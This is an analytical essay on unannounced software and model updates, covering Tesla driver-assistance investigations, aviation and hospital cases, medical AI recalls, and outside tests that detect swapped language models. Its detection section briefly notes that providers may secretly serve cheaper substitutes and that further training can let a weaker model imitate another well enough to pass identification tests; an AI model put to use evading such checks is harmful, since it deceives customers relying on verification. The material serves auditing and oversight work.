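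Owners whose cars already had radar got a less conspicuous notice. In 2022 Tesla began switching these cars to cameras only, starting with version 2022.20.9, as Cristovao describes in *Tesla transitioning its first radar vehicles to 'Tesla Vision'*. The release note, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Tesla Vision Update*, begins "Your vehicle is now running Tesla Vision!" In it, Tesla says the car relies on cameras, gives new limits for speed and following distance, and claims better overall safety, but doesn't mention radar. For cars that installed 2022.24, the note was also filed under the earlier 2022.20 release, so it didn't appear in the notes shown after installation.

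InsideEVs' *Tesla disconnecting radar during service appointments* reports that some owners learned of the change from service technicians, who told them their radar had been off for more than three months. On the owners' forum Tesla Motors Club, one member contrasted the update with the earlier change, when Tesla had asked buyers to acknowledge a statement about the missing sensor.

In a discussion of Not Tesla App's *2022.24.6 is updating vehicles to Tesla Vision*, several owners complained of more unneeded braking after the switch. One, who had driven more than 2,000 kilometres on the new version, found it smoother in normal motorway traffic but reported more strange braking, which he had hardly ever experienced with radar. These drivers knew about the change and chose to post about it, so their reports are weak evidence of how common the problem was. The 2022 switch came too late to explain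 the complaints that NHTSA had received by February of that year. If the sensors caused part of the rise in those complaints, most of that part followed either the change Tesla had announced or the earlier switch of FSD Beta cars, which already drove on cameras alone.

### Fixes by the same route, and investigations still open

Software updates can fix faults as well as introduce them. In January 2025, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner move a car around a parking area using a phone. The agency closed the case in April 2026 after Tesla sent out six updates, the first two within nine days of the investigation's opening. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) covers about 2.6 million cars and 97 crashes, nearly all with minor damage and none with injuries.

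In two of the crashes, snow covered the forward cameras and the car failed to detect the blockage. Four updates in January 2025 improved the detection of blocked cameras. After a car hit a garage gate, an update in February added a neural network that estimates which space is occupied. An update in November used object detections from another network. Every owner received all six updates. A recall requiring a workshop visit could hardly have reached so many cars so fast.

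The 159 recorded incidents occurred over millions of Summon sessions, a rate of fewer than 8 per 100,000, which supports NHTSA's view that the risk was low. But the agency did not publish incident rates before and after each update, so its summary shows that the fixes were delivered but not how well they worked. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) adds that another investigation, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars with Full Self-Driving and more than 50 reports of traffic violations.

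In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility to an engineering analysis and widened it from 2.4 million to 3.2 million cars, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. It has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either gave an alert about its cameras immediately before impact or gave none.

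Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the software that detects poor camera performance the next day. Tesla's own analysis suggests that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on the investigation. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes. The engineering analysis will examine the updates as well as the crashes, according to NHTSA's opening notice (2026).

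In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information, including one for an internal document about radar. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, relays a report by Electrek that the investigation also covers a 2024 change to the warning for degraded conditions. Tesla turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

By November 2026, federal filings listed three more fatal crashes with Autopilot or FSD engaged, according to *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026). Hill and Parkinson question how much the public can learn from redacted records. A system that was engaged during a crash did not necessarily cause it, and a filing alone is not enough to establish that a recent update contributed.

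Tesla has continued to release new versions without new explanations. FSD version 14.3.13 began reaching cars in October 2026 with the "same release notes" as the version before, according to a post on X relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026). The release was a silent update if it changed how the car drives. 24/7 Wall St. infers that Tesla was quietly fixing bugs, which is plausible, but unchanged notes are equally compatible with a retrained network, and owners have no way to tell which it was.

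### Two aviation cases

The following two cases are useful because accident investigators had flight recordings and aviation regulators had to decide how much pilots needed to know about software. Neither case involved machine learning.

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that thousands of pilots already flew, and they could move to it after a short computer-based course. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when that sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, had agreed to this.

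On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed with 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after MCAS again acted on a false reading, killing 157.

In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and counter it promptly with familiar controls. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that assumption in a safety recommendation report of September 2019 and found that Boeing had moved the stabiliser in simulator tests without reproducing the false sensor reading that could set off the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the stick shaker (which warns of a stall) or the conflicting airspeed and altitude warnings that the accident crews faced at the same time. The board concluded that Boeing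 had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses.

The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft the day before. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric stabiliser trim and completed the flight. Pilots could therefore recover without having heard of MCAS, but one crew's success under pressure is weak evidence that every crew would find the same procedure.

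In their final report of October 2019, Indonesia's investigators listed the missing information about MCAS as one of nine contributing factors. Others included the reliance on a single sensor, which a repair shop had miscalibrated, and poor records of the earlier fault. The recordings leave little doubt about what MCAS did, but it is harder to establish how much a description in the manual would have helped the pilots.

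The second crash suggests that informing airlines was not enough to prevent another accident. After the first crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration told airlines which procedure to use, and Boeing then described MCAS to them. According to the preliminary report by Ethiopian investigators, the crew switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required, but could not move the stabiliser by hand. The flight data show electric trim working again shortly before the final dive.

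In the Airbus case, the remedy was to bring back an older software version. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots. They diverted to Tampa, where several passengers went to hospital. Four weeks later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need, and that about 6,000 A320-family aircraft might be affected.

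The European regulator, EASA, issued an emergency order against software version L104 in a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons. Most affected aircraft could return to the previous version within a few hours, but some older ones needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed work.

The public evidence against L104 comes mostly from Airbus's analysis of one flight, and a fault caused by radiation is much harder to reproduce than a broken link between two chips. Pilots could hardly have detected the vulnerability by flying the aircraft, even if they had known about the new version. Airlines could protect them because records identified every aircraft with L104, which allowed airlines to ground each one until its software was replaced. NHTSA lacked equivalent information about Tesla's visibility update, even after a 17-month investigation.

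### Counting incidents without knowing the miles

A complaint count depends on how often a version misbehaves, how much people use it and how readily they complain. For a version *v*,

$$\text{complaints}_v = r_v \times m_v \times q_v$$

where *r* is the number of incidents per mile, *m* is the number of miles driven with the system on, and *q* is the share of incidents that drivers report. An investigator who wants to know whether an update made a car worse needs to compare *r* between versions, but a complaint count alone gives only the product.

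In the unexpected-braking case, Tesla had recorded 25,731 incidents, about 22 for every complaint to NHTSA. When drivers report so few incidents to the agency, publicity can greatly change the number of complaints. If the share of drivers who complained rose from 2% to 6%, complaints would triple with no change in the cars. Complaints rose by about that much in early 2022.

The absence of collisions is somewhat more informative. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true frequency is probably below 3/*n* (a standard approximation with 95% confidence). NHTSA counted 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates. If crashes were at least as likely to be recorded as harmless slowdowns, fewer than about one recorded incident in 8,600 would lead to a crash. This supports closing the case, but the limit is per recorded incident, not per mile, and it pools every software version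 in use over those years.

Even good mileage records may contain too little data to assess a short-lived release. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has one serious crash per five million miles, and that each car drives 30 miles a day with it on. In three weeks, 100,000 cars would have about 13 serious crashes. A version that doubled the risk would produce about 25, enough to cause concern. With 5,000 cars, the expected number would rise only from 0.6 to 1.3, which investigators could not distinguish from chance. Investigators of rare crashes therefore have to combine data from different versions or look for a mechanism, as Tesla's engineers did in October 2021.

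A carmaker could get much better evidence about more frequent events, such as unneeded braking or drivers taking over. When an update goes out in waves, similar cars run the old and new versions on the same days, often on the same roads and in the same weather. Comparing their incidents per mile would remove much of the effect of publicity, seasons and growing use, particularly if the cars logged the events automatically. Tesla is the company most likely to have the necessary data. NHTSA's summaries of the braking, Summon and visibility investigations don't include mileage for any version.

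## Hospital systems that changed without staff noticing

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston logged how often each alert in its outpatient record system fired, so researchers could measure the size of a malfunction in a way that NHTSA could not with Teslas. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman et al., 2016) describes four cases. For each, it compares the actual number of alerts with the number expected, estimated from the periods before and after the fault.

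| Alert | Cause | Duration | Effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug got a new internal code | About 39 months | 9,774 missing alerts | The alert failed during a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Accidental edit to the rule | 850 days | 176,708 missing alerts | Researchers graphed all 201 active alerts |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users complained immediately |
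| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | A drug classification service failed | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users complained almost immediately |

Amiodarone is a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid, so the hospital used an alert to prompt yearly thyroid tests for patients taking it. In November 2009 the drug's code changed from 40 to 7099, but the alert's rule still checked for 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code and still triggered alerts. New patients weren't due for an alert until they had taken the drug for a year, so at first nothing seemed different. The number of alerts then fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013 one of the researchers was demonstrating the alert when it failed on several test patients. The hospital fixed it the next day.

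The lead alert failed because someone had added conditions on sex and smoking status to its rule and left their values blank, so the rule could never be true. Someone later removed the conditions, which ended the fault before the researchers discovered it. The hospital's change log recorded neither edit, and an automatic audit log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. The hospital had written its own software and held the source code. A hospital that buys its record system would probably find it harder to reconstruct such a change.

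The upgrade included a code cleanup that was not supposed to affect reminders but more than tripled them. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. In the antiplatelet case, a classification service stopped classifying any drug, including aspirin, as an antiplatelet after a server restart, so every patient with coronary artery disease looked untreated. Users reported the problem quickly, but the hospital took weeks to find the cause.

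The faults that produced extra alerts lasted days or weeks, while those that suppressed alerts lasted years. Four cases are too few to estimate how much longer missing alerts usually go unnoticed, but users notice an unwanted action more readily than a missing one, as with Tesla's false braking. The alert counts also overstate the number of patients affected, because the same alert can fire several times in one visit. Wright and colleagues did not establish how many children missed a lead test.

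### Other hospitals

Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians responsible for a hospital's clinical software, to see whether other hospitals had similar problems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 reported at least one malfunction, and 19 reported malfunctions at least once a year. Eighteen had seen malfunctions connected with upgrades to the record software, and the same number had seen malfunctions connected with changes to codes or data fields.

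Users had reported malfunctions to 24 of the officers, but only nine had found any through ongoing testing. Eighteen had little or no confidence that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users. The officers came from a mailing list, and those who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to answer, which would make malfunctions look more common than they are. Relying on users' reports makes them look less common, since users rarely report missing alerts.

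Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, later reported similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including software faults at upgrades. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, added nine cases involving the codes for how a drug enters the body. Some of these malfunctions caused false alerts, and others suppressed alerts that should have fired.

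### Why this applies to models

The Brigham alerts followed fixed if-then rules, not rules learned from data. But risk models use the same codes, so a new code for amiodarone could also cut off one of their inputs. A model that loses one of fifty inputs usually keeps producing scores that are only slightly worse, which is even harder for staff to notice than a rule that stops firing because it lost its only trigger. An engineer who opened the lead rule could see the two blank conditions, but nobody can find a retrained model's new mistakes by reading its weights.

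Counting alerts each day would still reveal a shift in the scoring scale, like the one in the tuberculosis software that would have sent a laboratory 36% more tests. But it would not reveal an update that flags different patients in similar numbers, as happened with the interval cancers in Norway.

Most of the Brigham faults were accidents, while a supplier replaces a model on purpose and presumably tests the new one first. So although the case series is good evidence that hospitals can overlook a change for years, it provides little evidence about how often a new model makes things worse.

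### Recalls and the missing version number

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) attributed 242 of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures (*General Principles of Software Validation*, 2002). In 192 of those 242 recalls (79%), the defect came from a change made after the software was first produced and distributed. This suggests that thorough testing before a device's first sale would have prevented only a minority of the software recalls. The FDA gave no count of the changes that caused no trouble, so these figures don't show that most changes were harmful.

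*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) attributes only 11 of 162 recalls of AI-enabled devices (7%) to changes of any kind. Seven of the 11 were software changes, which account for 9% of the 75 recalls with a software-related cause.

The fall from 79% to 9% probably reflects how the recalls were classified more than any improvement in updates. The older analysis classified recalls by when the defect was introduced. The newer one uses the recall database's root causes, where "software design" is a separate category from "software design change". A bug introduced in version 3 could easily be recorded under "software design", which covers 68 of the AI recalls. Another 37 were still under investigation. Across all the devices in the study, AI or not, the two software-change categories make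 up about 8% of software-related recalls, so the low figure isn't specific to AI.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recall events among 950 devices. The categories other than "postmarket changes" add up to 180, which leaves two recalls in that category. The count excludes software updates that the maker did not label as recalls, so if a maker quietly corrects a faulty update in the next one, neither appears in the data. However, 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, so many of the faults may have been in the original product.

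*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices. It sorted problems into broad types such as software, output and usage, so a fault introduced by an update would be grouped with other software problems. None of these three studies breaks down recalls by software version.

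*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of AI devices for radiology had received version updates. It adds that the available records link updates to later adverse events only incompletely.

### Two versions of the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

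The first version of Epic's sepsis algorithm, released in 2018, did badly in outside tests. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* gives its claimed AUC as 0.76 to 0.83. A 2021 study found that it sorted patients correctly only 63% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several external studies.

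The model may have relied partly on what doctors already suspected, because one of its inputs was antibiotics, and doctors who prescribe them often think the patient has an infection. When it used only data from before patients received treatment or tests, it did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

Epic's second version is a substantially different model.

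| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Logistic regression with fixed coefficients | Boosted decision trees |
| Training | No local retraining | Trained or tuned on the hospital's own records |
| Definition of sepsis | Based on billing records | Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition |
| First hour, before a blood count is available | No restriction | Epic advises disregarding the score |

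Epic replaced its sepsis model openly, telling customers about the new version and working with them to install it, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes company documents that recommended local training and announced the new definition of sepsis onset. Customers can read full details of how Epic developed the model.

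Outsiders have had less information, and even the release date of version 2 is uncertain. Epic said August, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022), while Dutta and colleagues give November 2022. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1. A doctor who changes jobs could therefore end up using a different model under the same product name.

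*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1 and 2 of the model at four US health systems, using 227,091 hospital visits. Version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 ran unseen in the background. The researchers chose a threshold at each site that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
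|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the study | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site and threshold. The AUC of version 1 ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A hospital that moved to version 2 would have benefited on average, even if its staff didn't know about the change.

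But the last row of the table qualifies this result. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because version 2 has no reliable score for them. This removed roughly 580 patients at Michigan. Version 1 had no such restriction, but the researchers left these patients out of its results too, for consistency. The comparison therefore omits the patients most likely to lose useful predictions in the update. Version 1 may have been useless for them as well, but the study doesn't show whether it was.

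The published totals also don't show how many cases one version caught and the other missed. If each version catches 60% of cases, the new one may catch every case the old one caught, or as few as a third of them.

Clinicians also need to interpret the scores differently at each hospital. A score of 20 is above the 60% threshold at Michigan and well below it at the other three. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 for over five months without showing clinicians its scores. A threshold of 9 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. It caught 82% of sepsis cases, but only 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A nurse who had learned elsewhere to ignore single-digit scores would need to stop ignoring them there.

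At the four sites that Wong and colleagues studied, the clinical workflow changed only in which version of the model triggered the alerts. They do not report what the hospitals told ward staff. A supplier can fully inform a hospital about a new model while the staff who respond to its alerts see no sign of the change.

### Why harm from a model swap would be hard to find

None of these case series, recall studies and adverse-event analyses documents a patient harmed by an unannounced model swap. For medical AI more broadly, Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which 16% of 266 FDA reports on devices that use machine learning described actual harm. But such reports rarely separate the effects of the AI from those of the hardware, data transfer or user error.

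The lack of a documented case may mean this kind of harm is rare, because many updates are improvements and clinicians don't rely on a score alone. But the reporting systems would probably miss such harm even if it were fairly common.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 adverse-event reports on AI devices in the FDA's database. All of the reports lacked the event's location, and 32% lacked its date. Without a date, an investigator can't work out which version was running. The database classed two events as deaths, but both reports indicated no link between the death and the device.

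A single case may also give nobody a reason to file a report. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working properly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but no one doctor sees all 100.

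Deaths are hard to attribute for a similar reason. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 sepsis patients a year and 100 of them die, a rate close to those at the sites Wong and colleagues studied. An update then makes the model miss 50 patients a year whom the old version would have caught, and each is treated three hours late. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. If that increase is relative, the delays would add about 0.6 deaths a year among the 50. The hospital's yearly total would vary by about ten from chance alone, so nobody there could detect the difference. The same update at 100 hospitals would cause about 60 deaths a year.

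These numbers are invented, except for the death rate and the effect of delay, and the research on delay can't prove that delay caused the deaths. The example shows only that a harm too small for any one hospital to detect could be large in total. To find it, someone would have to pool outcomes from many hospitals and compare them before and after each hospital's installation date.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that incident reports include the product and its version, the system's output, and the user's response. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers tell the regulator every quarter about significant updates to training data. A nurse who doesn't know the model has changed can't report the new version number, so the software would have to record it with every score.

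## Audits of disclosure and tests that detect a swapped model

A hospital that uses a hosted language model sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back, but has no copy of the model. Its software can record a version number with every answer only if the provider supplies one. To learn that the provider has replaced the model, the hospital must rely on what the provider publishes or infer the change from the answers.

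### What providers publish

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall released the Silent Updates Scorecard. It covers nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven hosts that run other companies' models for customers. It scores the nine providers on 29 questions about what an outsider can learn from public documents, terms of service and ordinary use. Their scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI out of a possible 37, with an average of 16.4. The hosts were scored on a separate four-point scale, where six got 3 and Fireworks AI got 2.

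| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Documents names that always refer to one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which version each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Says which version its chatbot runs | 0 of 7 |
| Publishes figures from safety evaluations | 7 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders match a served model to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
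| Permits outside benchmarking | 3 of 9 |

A developer who wants a fixed model can pin a version by naming it in each request instead of an alias. But the developer still can't tell whether the provider's safety evaluation applies to that version. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 calls the tested models gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while developers request versions with names like gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't state which dated version produced its results.

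Anthropic comes closest to closing this gap because it names the version it evaluated, but some of its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions. Customers of any provider also have to trust that the model, system prompt and filters served under a name are the ones the provider tested.

Eight of the nine providers keep a change log, but only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) describe changes in how an existing model behaves. The logs cover new models and prices more reliably.

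One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so a second rater might have judged borderline cases differently. The total combines answers on very different matters, including how much notice a provider gives before retiring a model, so the individual answers are more useful than the ranking. The scorecard also measures disclosure rather than harm, so readers can't tell from a score whether a provider has made damaging changes.

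### Names that outlast their models

DeepSeek pointed the alias deepseek-chat at ten successive releases between May 2024 and December 2025, according to its *Change Log* (2026). Releases lasted nine weeks on average, and one lasted only seven days. A hospital that took three months to validate deepseek-chat would usually have finished with a different model from the one it started with.

The log lists each release by name and date, so these updates were not silent. But no entry includes a task on which the new version does worse, so a developer who read them all would have known that the model had changed but not what to check.

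A version number in the name doesn't guarantee a fixed model. The name deepseek-v4-flash referred to three models in under five months. DeepSeek introduced it in April 2026, moved it to a retrained version on 31 July and began routing it to a newer model, V4.1 Flash, on 10 September.

Giving each deployed version of a model a fixed identifier is technically feasible. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code calculated from the deployment's contents. Any change to the contents produces a different code, and customers can still use the older versions. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent elsewhere in their sample. A company could publish such a code without revealing the model, but customers would still have to trust the company to run the version the code identifies.

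The same model can also behave differently at different hosts. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't. A hospital that tested a model through OpenAI and then used it through Azure might find that the filter blocked some questions about self-harm. Together AI is the only host that discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

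### Contracts that restrict testing

Customers could test for themselves, but six of the nine providers have terms that may restrict this. Cohere's terms forbid using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five restrict the use of their services for competing products, and they could interpret that restriction to cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access under a clause of this kind, and news reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

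A hospital that tests a model for its own use is not a competitor, so those five clauses probably wouldn't stop it. They could be a bigger obstacle for a company that sells its own medical model and wants to publish a comparison. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or oversight.

### How to detect a change from outside

A black-box test uses only what the model returns. It usually works as follows:

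1. Send a fixed set of prompts many times while the right model is running, and keep the answers as a reference.
2. Later, send the same prompts again with the same settings.
3. Measure how much the two sets of answers differ, for instance by comparing how often each answer appears.
4. Compare batches from an unchanged model with each other, to see how large a difference chance alone produces.
5. Set the alarm at a level that unchanged batches rarely exceed. If they exceed it 5% of the time, the test has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

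A single response provides almost no evidence of whether a model has been replaced, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model recommends urgent referral for a borderline patient 70% of the time, and its replacement does so 50% of the time. Either model could easily have produced a single recommendation to refer. With 100 answers from each, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the difference about 80% of the time.

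A hospital that ran the test weekly with a 5% false alarm rate would get two or three false alarms a year, even if the model never changed. Lowering the rate would mean missing more real changes or collecting more answers for each test.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compared features of generated text such as word count, emotional tone and how predictable the wording was. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and set the false-alarm rate at 5%. With 22,000 texts in each collection, the test distinguished mixtures of two OpenAI models when their proportions differed by 4 or 5 percentage points, but not when they differed by 1 point.

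Those results are probably optimistic. The collections that differed by 1 point matched far more closely than independent samples of that size normally would, so they almost certainly shared most of their texts. A hospital would have to compare new answers with old ones, which adds random variation. The OpenAI models are also long out of date, and few hospitals would want to generate 22,000 texts for each check.

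A much cheaper method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Some providers return the highest of these probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent only the letter "x" and compared the probabilities for the first token of the response over time. In tests on small open models, this could detect a single step of further training. They estimate that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods.

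They then checked 189 endpoints, each giving access to one model at one provider, every hour for over four months. With hourly checks, a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced hundreds of false alarms per endpoint each year, so they counted only very large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, nearly all involving models with openly available weights.

No provider confirmed any of these changes. The researchers say they contacted four providers. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation, which suggests a true rate below about one change per endpoint every two years, although GPT-4o on Azure did show one change.

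Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned the probabilities this method needs. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid needing them by looking for prompts where two different first tokens are about equally likely. A small change in the model can then change which one is more likely, and this is visible in the output text. Their test costs about a thirtieth as much as existing methods.

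### Partial swaps and honest variation

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address a harder case, where a provider secretly answers only a tenth of requests with a cheaper model. Their test, from October 2026, works on models whose weights anyone can download. The tester runs the advertised model locally and calculates how improbable each returned response would be if that model had written it:

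$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of the token at position $t$, the negative logarithm of its probability under the advertised model. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal when the advertised model chooses the token. Responses from the advertised model mostly score near 0. A high score means a response contains words that model would seldom choose.

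Honest providers run the same model with different settings, often without documenting them. They may penalise repetition, add a system prompt, or change the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. A test for swapped models that allowed for only one setup would wrongly flag many of these providers.

API-TAIL finds the temperature at which the scores in a batch balance out around zero, then counts the responses that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers ran the right model under 16 to 19 honest configurations and chose a count that each would exceed at most about 5% of the time. On 26 endpoints they classed as honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%.

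The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect a 10% swap when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B.

| Model that wrote 10% of the responses | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Related model with a different architecture | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
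| Model from another company | 100% | 100% |

For a second advertised model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, the test detected 89% to 100% of such swaps. Two older methods, adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings, detected none of the main swaps on short responses.

The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect, and also the most like an ordinary update. When it was served from its developer's own platform and the responses were long, API-TAIL detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it produced a quarter of the responses. An ordinary update replaces all the responses, which would make the change easier for most tests to detect. But API-TAIL is designed to discount shifts that affect a whole batch, and the researchers did not test replacing more than 25% of responses.

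Whether a flag is a false alarm also depends on who is testing. In 79% of tests on short responses and 99% of tests on long ones, *API-TAIL* flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt. These flags are false alarms if the aim is to catch cheating, but a hospital might want to know about the added prompt because it could change the model's advice. The hospital might also want to know about a change in temperature, which the test is designed to ignore.

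Outsiders can't run OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models locally, so API-TAIL can't test them. Customers can compare new answers with old ones, which may reveal a change but not which model now answers. *AgentProv* (2026) proposes testing which tools a model chooses in a given situation, since small prompt changes rarely affect that choice. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of models tried, but it too needs a trusted reference. A dishonest provider could also try to defeat such checks. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research in which further training let a weaker model imitate another well enough to pass identification tests.

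### When the provider's own systems go wrong

Customers can also get the wrong configuration by accident. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for an upcoming option that accepts much longer texts. The fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, according to an unofficial copy of the company's account, *a postmortem of three recent issues*. On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

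Two other faults overlapped with it. One corrupted some output, and the other came from a compiler, which translates the model's code for the hardware. Together they produced what Anthropic called "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause".

Detailed user reports helped to find the faults, according to Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025). The company published its full account on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. A developer who had pinned Sonnet 4 would presumably have seen the same model name throughout.

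Outside testing would probably have missed the fault in its first weeks. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a batch of 200 would contain one or two misrouted requests, and API-TAIL raises an alarm only if at least six responses are unusual. At 16%, the batch would contain about 32, but their responses might not have been unusual enough to count.

In spring 2026 the product around the model changed while the model stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its programming assistant worse:

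- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the assistant faster, and told users in the product.
- On 26 March, a faulty update began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep responses short, which contributed to worse programming.

Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. In later tests, the instruction about length lowered performance on one evaluation by 3%. Developers who used the models directly, without the assistant, were unaffected. A hospital that buys a finished product should therefore test that product, not just the underlying model.

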